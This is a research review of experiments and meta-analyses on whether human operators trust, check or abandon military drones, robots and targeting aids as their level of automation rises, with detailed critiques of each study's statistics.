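The finding about photographs is weak. Rebensky and colleagues first tested trust ratings and photographs together and got a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Researchers normally go on to test each measure separately only if the joint test is significant. The figures for the photographs also disagree slightly. The printed test statistic (F = 2.68) corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, while the printed effect size implies a statistic of about 2.87, which does give the reported 0.039. One of the two is probably a misprint, and the result is borderline either way. Rebensky and colleagues also report no tests between pairs of levels for the photographs, so although the average was highest under advice, advice may not really differ from consent, or even from veto.

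The flat trust ratings are also only weak evidence that the level of automation has no effect on trust. If the true differences in trust were as large as those in the sample, an experiment of this size would detect them only about one time in three. The result does make a large drop in trust at the veto level unlikely, since the average rating there was slightly higher than under advice or consent.

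Rebensky and colleagues excluded eight of the 49 people who finished the experiment, two for limited English and six because their trust ratings or photograph counts lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. With 47 people and two measures, about four would be that far out if the scores followed a bell curve, so six is not suspicious. But the exclusions matter for this question because a person who photographs everything, or who rates their trust near zero, is the kind of operator who has given up on the drones, though some of the six may have been extreme in the other direction. If a higher level of automation mostly pushes a few people to extremes, an analysis without those people could miss the effect.

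Participants also spent only five minutes at each level of automation, and had practised only at the manual one. Five minutes is enough time to react to an unfamiliar menu, but probably too little to become bored with supervising, lose skill, or form a stable view of how often the drones are wrong.

### Consent, veto and the time spent checking

Consent also produced the best performance in an older experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in which one person controlled several simulated vehicles under manual control, consent or veto. Rebensky and colleagues, who report that the automation was 95 percent reliable, say manual control did nothing to reduce the operator's workload, while veto left the operator too removed from the decisions to intervene well. A force can therefore perform worse after moving from consent to veto, even if none of its operators object.

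Ruff continued this line of work for the US Air Force. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of experiments in a more detailed simulator, where one person supervised several drones and the experimenters could set the level of automation for each task separately. In the first experiment, people planned routes for one or three drones at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high, because they spent time checking the routes an imperfect aid had produced.

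Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing partial abandonment at a higher level of automation. The operators kept the machine switched on but spent some of the time it was supposed to save checking its routes. Whether that was disuse depends on how many bad routes they caught and how serious a bad route would have been.

A later experiment in the same simulator had a nearly opposite result. With the router at its higher level, participants grew complacent and missed a routing error that came after a run of correct routes. At its lower level, the router's reliability affected their performance less. The two results are compatible, because operators at a low level do much of the work whatever they think of the machine, while those at a high level have to decide how much to check. They can check too much while the machine is new and too little once it has been right for a while.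 That sequence is a guess, because Ruff and Calhoun did not follow the same people from checking too much to checking too little.

These experiments also showed that the automation level of one task can affect work on another. Participants had to assign new photography jobs to the drones and then reroute the drones to carry them out, and the experimenters set each task to a low or a high level of automation. People finished both tasks faster when the levels matched, and in a harder version they also did better on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which an operator acts on a false belief about what the automation is currently set to do. An observer could easily mistake the resulting hesitation for reluctance to use the automation. Routing performance alone is also not enough to judge how operators respond to a more automated router, just as the photographs in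 the other simulation concerned a job whose level had never changed.

### When operators can choose the level

People in most of these experiments could not choose the level of automation. In one of the Air Force experiments, they could change it at any time for the image analysis task. Highly extraverted participants chose veto, the highest level, and less extraverted participants chose consent. The correlation was very strong, but this research used small groups (a related experiment had 12 participants), and strong correlations between personality and behaviour often shrink in larger samples. If this one holds in larger samples, two operators given the same drone could choose different levels because of their personalities rather than the drone's performance.

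Participants took slightly longer over the images when they set the level of automation themselves than when software adjusted it for them, but they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that making the choice kept participants alert.

Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, tested a more intrusive kind of machine authority. Twenty people at a British university steered a simulated rescue robot through a building to find a victim and bring the robot back. They could drive it with a joypad or click on a destination and let it drive itself. For ten of them, only the human could switch modes. For the other ten, the robot could switch too, so it could take the controls from someone who was driving badly. In each run, the experimenters disturbed the robot's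 sensors for 30 seconds and distracted the operator for another 30, so that each would sometimes drive worse than the other.

The second group trusted the robot slightly more than the first, at 4.71 out of 5 against 4.39, though the difference was not significant. Their trust rose from 4.6 in the first run to 4.9 in the fifth. If people abandon machines that take decisions away from them, this group should have trusted the robot less and driven it by hand more. The robot drove itself for about 77 percent of the time in the second group and 80 percent in the first, but the comparison is not quite fair because the 77 percent partly reflects switches the robot made itself. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

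How well people understood the robot seems to have mattered more than who was allowed to switch. In the second group, those who felt they and the robot understood each other's intentions took the controls less often and finished sooner. This fits the idea that operators step in when they can't tell what a machine is about to do, although the feeling of understanding might equally have come from runs that went smoothly. Chiou and colleagues also looked at locus of control, which is how far people believe they determine what happens in their lives. People with a strong sense of control trusted the robot less only in the group where it could not overrule them, although one might expect them to resent a robot that could.

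Operators often can't judge the work of each robot in a swarm. Chiou and colleagues describe research by Nam and colleagues on a swarm with a built-in aid that suggested when to change its level of autonomy. When operators could not easily tell how well the swarm was performing, the shape of its formation affected their trust. An operator may then give up on a swarm because it looks disorganised, whatever its level of autonomy. Rebensky and colleagues cite this research and the 2002 experiment on consent as evidence that the level of automation can affect trust as the number of drones grows. In their own study, trust ratings stayed flat across levels, but participants supervised four drones, so the result doesn't rule out an effect with more.

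### Handing over more work

*Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021) examined delegation instead of withdrawal. Its 20 participants at the US Naval Postgraduate School, most of them officers, fought a simulated forest fire in a game called C3Fire. They believed a software agent was helping them, but the helper was a member of the research team following a script in another room. At the lowest level of automation, the agent refilled one truck per request. At the middle level, it could take an order for two trucks and warned when a truck was low on water. At the highest level, it could take an order for three and asked permission to refill more, which the participant granted by typing one letter.

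The median number of tasks that participants handed over rose from 14 at the lowest level of automation to 20.5 at the highest. (The thesis reports a test statistic of 49.7, but the maximum possible with 20 people and three conditions is 40, so the exact strength of the result is uncertain.) The rise is evidence against a general reluctance to use more automated agents. But the median number of messages barely changed, at 14, 15 and 15. Participants handed over more tasks per message because one message could now cover several trucks, so they may have been no more willing to rely on the agent.

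Everyone also played the levels in the same order, from lowest to highest, so practice could explain some of the rise. Participants' confidence in the agent showed no clear trend. All of the first ten participants said they had worked best with the agent at its highest level, while most of the second ten named the middle one. The main change in procedure for the second ten was that the experimenter pointed out the agent's message about a second fire if they had missed it. Only four of the first ten had noticed that fire, although the agent announced it in the chat window. An analyst who saw only the log might conclude that the other six had chosen to ignore the agent. Brown and colleagues attribute the missed messages to the chat window, which gave no sound or visual cue when a message arrived.

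### Does the operator still feel responsible?

Operators might abandon machines at higher levels of automation because they remain responsible for decisions they no longer make. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, tested part of this with 33 people who watched videos of a ground robot carrying supplies while a drone flew about ten seconds ahead and sent back pictures. At the lower level, the robot stopped at a possible obstacle and prompted the operator either to let it continue or to take over. At the higher level, it stopped briefly and went on by itself, and the operator could not intervene.

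Participants felt more responsible for the mission when the robot asked them than when they had no control, and they did not find the work more mentally demanding. If operators generally react this way, leaving them out of decisions gives them less reason to take the job back and more reason to stop paying attention. This may be different in a military unit, where a commander could hold the operator responsible regardless of how the operator felt. Participants at the higher level of automation also had no veto, whereas operators with a veto can still reverse a decision and so have some responsibility for it.

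The experiment can't show whether people would have abandoned the robot more often at the higher level of automation, because they had no way to do so. At the lower level, they were more likely to take over when the drone's picture showed an obstacle that the robot's own camera did not. The disagreement between the machines prompted these takeovers, since the level of automation stayed the same. The road ahead of the robot was in fact clear in those scenes, so the takeovers were unnecessary, but they were reasonable given that the drone's picture showed a blocked road.

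### The experiments side by side

In most of these experiments, operators could not switch the machine off and faced no consequences if the mission failed. The results are therefore better evidence about when operators check and correct a machine than about when they refuse to use it.

| Study | Levels compared | Reliability | Participants | What operators reported | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
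| Rebensky and colleagues | Manual, advice, consent, veto | About 92% throughout | 41 | No significant difference in trust | Most photographs by hand under advice; most wrong labels left under veto |
| Ruff and Calhoun (several experiments) | Low to high, set for each task | Imperfect; varied in some | 12 in one, 24 in another | Trust left largely to later research | Slower checking at a high level in one; a missed error at a high level in another |
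| Chiou and colleagues | Robot can or cannot change its own level | Sensors disturbed for 30 seconds per run | 20 | Trust 4.71 against 4.39, not significant | Robot drove itself 77% against 80% of the time |
| Brown and colleagues | Three, with larger orders at each step | A person following a script | 20 | No clear trend in confidence | More tasks handed over, in about as many messages |
| Andersson and Othman | Robot asks, or acts alone | Drone's picture wrong in some scenes | 33 | More responsibility when the robot asks | No comparison possible, as operators could not intervene at the higher level |

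## Do operators reject a targeting or command aid more often when it decides more?

In most of the experiments, people were more likely to go along with an aid's mistake when it recommended an action than when it only supplied information. Operators might be expected to resist a targeting aid more as it takes over more of the decision, because an attack, unlike a wrong label on a drone's map, can't always be undone. But these experiments cover only the lower levels of automation, and no aid in them could attack a target by itself.

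### Redirecting a missile in flight

When the US Navy was developing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that could switch targets in flight, the designers had to decide how much of the switching to automate. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested one possible aid on 64 undergraduates from a systems engineering class, since the new missile had no operators yet.

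Each student got a printed table of missiles and targets, including a target that had just appeared. The table showed which missiles could still reach the new target and how much time was left to redirect each one. The students had to circle the best missile. They did this once with the table alone and once with an aid that ranked three candidates, marking the best fit with a black circle and a poor fit with a white one. The ranking accounted for flight time, the priority of each missile and target, and how long a missile could keep circling. For half of the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because they had intelligence that the algorithm could not use. Cummings and Guerlain have in mind intelligence such as a forecast that another target will soon appear.

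Students decided much faster with the ranking (p < 0.001), but not significantly more accurately (p = 0.222). Those given a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those given a correct one (p = 0.024) but did not take longer to decide, which suggests that few of them took time to work out why the ranking and the intelligence disagreed.

Cummings and Guerlain's experiment does not show that people accept recommendations more readily as the level of automation rises. It compared no recommendation with a ranked one, which is roughly the step from manual to advice, and the difference in mistakes was between right and wrong advice at the same level. It also does not show that the wrong ranking misled students, because the problem may simply have been harder when there was intelligence to consider. To rule this out, they would have needed to compare the wrong ranking with the same intelligence and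 no ranking, and they report no such comparison. They also used a statistical test meant for pairs of answers from the same person, although each student saw the ranking only once, so the p-value of 0.024 is uncertain. They say that the result does not establish cause and effect.

They were still worried enough to leave the ranking out of the next prototype. That version found all the missiles that could reach the new target and reported them to the operator (level 7 on the ten-level list), but did not help the operator choose among them. The operator would not have to search through as many as 128 missiles, the most the Navy expected to launch in one strike, but would still have to think about the choice.

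### A higher-level display that users found too thin

Military users have also complained about aids that do more. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe preliminary reactions to two displays for matching missiles to missions. The lower-level display listed the details of each missile and mission and did some simple filtering. The higher-level one showed the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. Military personnel generally agreed that the lower-level display was too much work, but felt the higher-level one did not give them enough detail to understand the problem fully.

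British rail signallers had a similar difficulty, and stepped in when they couldn't tell what their software would do next. But the missile planners' complaint is not evidence that they would have rejected the higher-level display, since they disliked the alternative too. A heavy workload might also leave operators unable to manage without an aid they distrust. In a simulation that Cummings and colleagues describe, people who supervised 16 missiles at once performed significantly worse than those who supervised 8 or 12.

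### Describing the situation or recommending an action

In a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury, participants in a simulated air defence task identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them, with help from an imperfect aid. The aid showed some participants only whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and gave others a recommended action. When the aid was wrong, it did more harm to the decisions of those who had received a recommendation. People who know only an aircraft's status still have to decide what to do, which probably gives them another chance to notice that something is wrong.

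Cummings and Guerlain cite a later experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, that included the comparison missing from the Tomahawk study. Pilots given accurate advice did better than those with no aid. Pilots given wrong advice did worse than those with no aid, so the advice had led some of them into mistakes they would not have made alone.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also varied how often the aid was right, which was either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Their 18 participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One aid only organised the information about possible matches. Three others recommended matches, ranging from one that ranked all the options to one that presented only the best.

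Participants decided faster with a correct aid than by hand. When a usually reliable aid made a mistake, their accuracy fell more with any of the three aids that made recommendations than with the one that organised information. When the aids were less reliable, mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds. A likely explanation is that participants checked recommendations less when most of them were good. If so, operators are especially at risk of accepting wrong recommendations from more reliable aids, which are also the ones a force is most likely to give more authority.

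The main contrast was between informing and recommending. It does not follow that people accept more mistakes with every further step up the scale.

### How reliable a recommendation has to be

Sarter and Schroeder advised designers to show only the status of a situation unless the aid is perfectly reliable. If the aim is the highest overall accuracy, that is too strict. Suppose that, compared with a status display, a recommendation raises the operator's accuracy by $g$ when the aid is right and lowers it by $\ell$ when the aid is wrong. With an aid of reliability $r$, recommending gives better results when

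$$r\,g > (1-r)\,\ell, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

In a made-up example, an operator makes 100 engagement decisions with an aid that is right 80 percent of the time. The aid's recommendations raise the operator's accuracy from 90 to 95 percent when they are right and lower it from 70 to 50 percent when they are wrong.

| Per 100 decisions | Status only | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
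| Mistakes when the aid was right | 8 | 4 |
| Mistakes when the aid was wrong | 6 | 10 |
| Total mistakes | 14 | 14 |

Here $g$ is 5 points and $\ell$ is 20, so the break-even reliability is 80 percent, and the two displays produce the same number of mistakes. But the recommendation cuts disuse from 10 to 5 percent and raises misuse from 30 to 50 percent. A similar trade-off could explain the Tomahawk result, where the ranking made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

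The two kinds of mistake are also unlikely to be equally harmful. If each mistake made with a wrong aid does five times as much harm, because it tends to mean attacking the wrong target rather than missing an opportunity, the break-even reliability rises to about 95 percent. The findings of Rovira and colleagues also suggest that $\ell$ may grow as the aid improves and people stop checking it, so designers can't measure $g$ and $\ell$ on an early version and assume that they will still hold for a better one.

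### Advice from an algorithm or a human analyst

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries to find out when people follow an algorithm's wrong advice and when they reject its right advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

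Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which participants read had been through extensive testing and training or was still going through it. Recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

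This experiment varied the adviser but kept the level of automation the same. The adviser only made suggestions, and the participant always made the final decision. The experiment therefore shows how future officers respond to a machine's advice, but it can't show whether people reject a machine more often when it decides more.

Cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of rounds with advice, compared with 23 percent for the public. (Elsewhere Kahn and colleagues give 6.5 and 11.6 percent, a similar ratio.) Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made almost no difference to the cadets, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Neither factor significantly affected how often the public changed their answers.

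Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible, since testing usually improves advice, but the well-tested adviser in this experiment was no more likely to be right, so the cadets who gave it more weight gained nothing. Similarly, when a force raises a machine's level of automation, operators may accept more of its output before they have seen how well it works if they take the new authority as a sign that the machine has passed its tests.

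### Did the cadets reject good advice?

To measure automation bias and algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and members of the public did so in 9 percent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

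The public may have changed their answers partly because they found the task hard. They got only 52 percent right in practice, which is close to guessing, while cadets got 77 percent. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to their first answer. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this, but the groups also differed in their training and answered three years apart, so the experiment can't show that military education caused the difference between them.

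The figures for algorithm aversion were much higher and nearly the same in both groups, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. Cadets were counted as rejecting good advice 229 times and following bad advice 20 times. The 229 probably includes many cases in which the cadet did not reject the advice, so the comparison probably overstates how much more common rejection was.

Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 trials for cadets. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so we would expect about 524 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer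 after the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms.

The result changes considerably under a rough correction that counts only trials where cadets first disagreed with the AI. If the AI was right in half of the 516 trials, it gave correct advice 258 times. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 199 of them already matched that advice, which leaves about 59 disagreements. Cadets switched to the AI's answer in 29 of these and kept their own in about 30. In the 258 trials with wrong advice, they would have started with the right answer in about 199 and abandoned it in 20.

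On these assumptions, cadets accepted about half of the AI's good corrections and a tenth of its bad ones. Refusals of good advice would still outnumber acceptances of bad advice, but by 30 to 20 instead of 229 to 20. This adjustment is approximate, because time pressure probably made the cadets' first answers less accurate than in practice, which would mean more refusals. Kahn and colleagues point out that some refusals may reflect confidence in the first answer rather than distrust of the AI.

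Attitudes to AI predicted these choices poorly. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on an index of trust in AI (0.61 versus 0.59) but changed their answers far less often.

### False alarms from a simple aid

Rejection is easier to study with aids that raise alarms, because operators see many alarms and can come to ignore them, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias...*, tested this with sonar images of the seafloor. Seventy people from a Canadian university looked for mines with an aid that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The level of automation stayed low throughout because the aid only marked possible mines and left the decision to the participant.

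The aid was right in 83 percent of images at both settings, but the kind of mistake it made differed. The first four rows below follow from the design, in which half of the images held a mine. The last row applies the same error rates to a seafloor where only one image in 100 holds a mine.

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines boxed, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| Empty images boxed, out of 50 | 6 | 12 |
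| Chance that a boxed image holds a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Chance that an unboxed image is empty | 80% | 88% |
| Chance that a boxed image holds a mine, if 1 in 100 does | 6% | 4% |

Doubling the false alarms did not significantly change how much participants trusted the aid. Participants who were told the false-alarm rate in advance trusted the aid more than those who were not (p = 0.040). Knocton and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced trust among people who didn't know the rate, but their results show no significant effect of this kind.

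Participants who didn't know the aid's false-alarm rate reported mines more readily when the rate was higher and the aid boxed more images, while those who knew the rate hardly changed. The uninformed participants' answers shifted in the same direction as the aid's, which is closer to automation bias than to crying wolf. The shift may not have hurt their performance much, because participants were generally reluctant to report mines even though half of the images contained one.

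After some practice, these participants were right 84 percent of the time without the aid and 81 or 82 percent with it. Switching it off would not have made them less accurate, and would therefore have been a reasonable choice rather than disuse.

The last row of the table shows why operators at sea may reject far more alarms than volunteers in a laboratory. When mines are rare, about 19 in 20 alarms are false, even at the better setting. An operator who dismisses nearly all of them after a quick look may be using the aid well, provided the look is enough to spot the real mine. The share of alarms an operator rejects therefore depends heavily on how common mines are, and is a poor measure of trust on its own.

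### Trust that falls although the aid stays the same

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested a similar aid under more realistic conditions. Service members trained for the work searched sonar data for threats over about 24 hours without sleep, and the researchers analysed data from 36 people. The aid circled possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The researchers built it to make the same kinds of mistakes as equipment in service, at about the same rates, and did not change its behaviour between sessions.

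Operators' accuracy with the aid held steady through the night, but their trust in it fell. They also became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This matters because commanders use an operator's stated confidence to decide what to send to investigate. Neither the aid's level of automation nor its reliability had changed, so researchers who survey operators at the end of a long shift could easily mistake the effects of tiredness for a problem with the aid. But by the last session, operators had also spent hours looking at the aid's false alarms, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of those false alarms from that of tiredness.

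This kind of experiment would be a good way to test the effect of the level of automation. Smith and colleagues measured misuse by the wrong circles that operators accepted, and disuse by the right ones that they rejected. An experimenter could run the same search with an aid that marked its finds as threats unless the operator objected, and use the same two measures to see whether the higher level produced more rejection.

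### Why wrong advice leads to acceptance

The evidence so far suggests that when a targeting aid recommends actions instead of only giving information, people accept its mistakes more often and do not reject it more often. The best support comes from Rovira and colleagues, Crocoll and Coury, and Sarter and Schroeder, with weaker support from the Tomahawk experiment.

Cummings and Guerlain's method for planning their aid offers an explanation. They drew the decision as a ladder, in which the operator notices the target, finds the missiles that could reach it, compares them, predicts what would happen with each, and picks one. A recommendation lets the operator jump from noticing the target to picking the missile. During the steps in between, the operator might have remembered that another target was about to appear. An operator who skips those steps has less reason to object to the recommendation,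 because they don't know what is wrong with it.

People in these experiments also had little chance to discover the aid's mistakes. The Tomahawk students saw the ranking once, and the sonar participants got no feedback after their training. They might have rejected the aid much more readily if someone had told them its advice had sent a missile to the wrong place.

None of these targeting experiments tested consent or veto, so the case for those levels is indirect. The drone operators left the most wrong labels in place under veto, which suggests that wrong acceptance keeps growing as automation increases. Time limits would add to it. According to Cummings and colleagues, operators have about 15 seconds to veto an engagement in the Patriot air defence system's automatic mode. An operator who doubts the machine's decision but can't resolve the doubt in that time has, in effect, accepted the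 decision.

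## What do the reviews and meta-analyses conclude?

Reviews that pool many experiments find that more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at coping when the machine breaks down. They also find that people trust machines more when the machines perform well. The reviews do not measure how often operators abandon a machine at different levels of automation, so they provide only indirect evidence on that question.

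### Eighteen experiments on more and less automation

The most relevant meta-analysis is by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), who pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two "degrees" of automation, which combine level and stage. A machine counts as more automated if it does more within one stage of the task, or if it also takes on a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, starting with manual work at zero, but did not estimate how much more automated one condition was than another.

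They ranked the results too. If two conditions differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank, and otherwise the two tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. The drone simulation by Rebensky and colleagues, which came later, shows how this works. Its participants identified more targets under consent and veto than under manual and advice, with no significant difference within either pair. Of the six possible pairs of levels, four are in the expected order and two are tied. Tau divides the four by the geometric mean of the untied pairs in each ranking (six for level, four for performance):

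$$\tau = \frac{4}{\sqrt{6 \times 4}} \approx 0.82.$$

A gain of about four percentage points gets a score close to the maximum because tau measures how consistently results improve with automation, not how much they improve.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
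| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |

The result for routine performance is the best supported, since 12 of the 16 experiments found better performance with more automation. The workload result is weaker than Onnasch and colleagues report. They give a p-value of 0.056, but their test statistic (−1.28 with 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11. After a breakdown, people did worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments.

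The losses seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments tested this change, and their average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. But their figures for each experiment show that the −0.90 comes from only two of the six, both by a group that included Onnasch and Manzey. The other seven experiments with a breakdown average about −0.17, which could easily be chance. The meta-analysis also doesn't independently support the finding that people accept more mistakes from aids that recommend actions, because three of the experiments behind that finding are among its 18.

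### Why the cost of a breakdown is not abandonment

In the breakdown measure, the machine stops working and participants have to do its job by hand. The experimenter causes the breakdown, so participants haven't chosen to abandon the machine. For the drone operator, this would be like the labelling software crashing mid-mission.

If a breakdown does a lot of harm, that suggests, if anything, that people had been relying on the machine. An operator who had already switched off the labelling would lose nothing in a crash and would be in better practice than one who had left it on. So if more automation drove people to work by hand, breakdowns should do less harm at higher levels of automation, but on average they do more. This is only weak evidence against abandonment, because participants who cannot refuse a machine may lose touch with the task even if they don't trust the machine at all.

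The measure of situation awareness contains some evidence about misuse, because Onnasch and colleagues counted it as a loss of awareness when people followed wrong advice or missed a problem that the machine had not flagged. They had no matching category for disuse, so an operator who rejected good advice, or spent ten minutes checking it, would lower only the score for routine performance.

Only one of the 16 experiments found worse routine performance with more automation. Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) had Air Force personnel plan routes for drones, and this appears to be the experiment in which people took longer because they were checking the routes. If so, the result in the meta-analysis that looks most like partial abandonment is recorded as poor performance.

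Research on cars has a similar emphasis. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of how hard drivers work, where they look and what else they do while the car partly drives itself. A driver who looks away from the road more is probably relying on the car more, but these measures do not show how many drivers switch the system off.

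### Trust follows performance, but level has no number

A second group of meta-analyses pools studies of trust. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, is probably the one military authors cite most. It separates correlations from experiments that compared groups. For the experiments, the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations.

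| What might affect trust in a robot | Correlation (studies) | Cohen's d (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Its other attributes, such as appearance and distance | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| The person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| The task, team and surroundings | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

Performance here includes reliability, failure rate and false alarms. A d of 0.71 means a typical person working with the better robot trusted it more than about 76 percent of those working with the worse robot did theirs. Hancock and colleagues give no separate figure for level of automation, so their analysis doesn't show whether a higher level raises trust, lowers it or has no effect.

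The figures for performance are also less certain than the analysis suggests. Hancock and colleagues give the correlation of 0.34 a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.43. The interval is narrow because they calculated it as if all 607 people had taken part in one study. But results varied widely across the five studies, and chance explains only about 3 percent of that variation. An interval that allowed for it would probably include zero. Performance probably still matters to trust, since many single experiments show that it does, but 0.34 is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular squadron.

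*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), by Schaefer and colleagues, extended the work from robots to automation in general. It drew on 30 studies that compared groups and 16 that reported correlations. Trust had a correlation of 0.41 with factors related to the automation and 0.16 with factors related to the person. The 0.41 figure combines all the automation factors, so it does not isolate the effect of the level of automation either.

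Personal differences may matter more for AI. Li and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of trust in AI by Kaplan and colleagues, which sorted the influences on trust into the same three groups of human, machine and context. They report that it found lonely people tend to trust AI less, people who like innovation trust it more, and trust is higher in cultures that dislike uncertainty.

These findings all concern trust, which the robot studies nearly always measured with a single rating after one session with the robot. Patton found only a weak average correlation, 0.15, between trust ratings and dependence on automation. If a machine feature correlated 0.34 with trust and affected use only through trust, its correlation with use would be about 0.34 × 0.15, or 0.05. Even a large pooled effect of automation level on trust would therefore not show that operators are more likely to abandon machines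 that are more automated.

### What the military reviews conclude

Two reviews written for defence readers rely less on numbers. One is *Trusted Partners*, a paper from a Washington research centre. In it, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) describe the opposite risks of a "trust gap", where people leave good machines unused, and automation bias, where they follow bad ones. They do not say that either becomes more likely as the level of automation rises. They also found that little US military research directly addressed trust. In the 2020 research budget, only 18 of 789 items on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI contained the word "trust", though many more covered related subjects such as reliability.

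*Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023), a review from Norway's defence research institute, divides military AI into software that analyses data, software that runs vehicles and weapons, and software that helps commanders plan. Mayer expects operators to trust the data software readily, partly because they may not notice how much it is doing, and expects trust in physical machines to be harder to establish. This complicates any simple link between level of automation and abandonment. Software that decides which radar signals an operator sees may be highly automated, but the operator can't abandon it without knowing it is there.

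Mayer relies on two broader reviews. Hoff and Bashir (2015) divide trust into a person's general tendency to trust machines, the effect of the situation, and what the person learns from using the machine. A higher level of automation could affect trust through the situation, by raising the stakes, and through learning, by changing which mistakes the operator sees. O'Neill and colleagues (2022) describe autonomous agents as team members that fill roles humans would otherwise fill. That description distinguishes a teammate from a tool by its role, but does not imply that people will reject the teammate.

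Mayer writes that operators redirecting Tomahawk missiles seemed more willing to accept a machine's recommendations as the level of automation rose. This is his one direct statement about level, and it contradicts the idea that automation drives operators away, but it is no better supported than that idea. He cites a paper by Cummings on controlling swarms, and the experiment behind it is probably the Tomahawk test on engineering students, which did not measure acceptance at successively higher levels.

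### Where could the claim have come from?

Onnasch and colleagues, Hancock and colleagues, Konaev and colleagues, and Mayer do not say that a higher level of automation makes operators more likely to abandon a machine, but several passages come close enough that a reader could mistake them for that claim.

Hancock and colleagues give the anecdote of SWORD, an armed ground robot that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. Malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, so soldiers did not trust it to behave safely and never used it in the field. They rejected it because it was unreliable. It was also remotely controlled, which puts it near the bottom of the scale of automation. Hancock and colleagues add that soldiers have left other robots in their boxes because the robots had a bad reputation or looked complicated to operate. Neither reason is that the robots had too much authority.

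The longer Army version of their analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), also says that distrustful operators turn off or disable automation that could help them. It cites a 1988 article by Sorkin about people turning off alarms. An alarm gives information and leaves the decision to the human, so this well-known case also involves a low level of automation.

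Research on moral decisions offers a better argument for the claim. Konaev and colleagues report that people are averse to machines making morally relevant decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. This matches the findings of Bigman and Gray (2018), whose participants judged what machines should be allowed to do in hypothetical cases but were not using a machine they could abandon. If operators share this aversion, they might resist a machine that moves from recommending strikes to carrying them out, but not a cargo drone that starts choosing its own route.

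Li and colleagues cite evidence that control matters too. In one experiment, people were less averse to an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its results, even slightly. In another, people trusted AI-assisted nursing plans more when told that humans kept control of the decisions. Both findings suggest that taking away people's control over the final decision can reduce acceptance. But a drone operator with a veto still has that control, so the findings apply best to levels of automation where the human has no say. At those levels, an operator may be able to abandon the machine only by refusing to deploy it.

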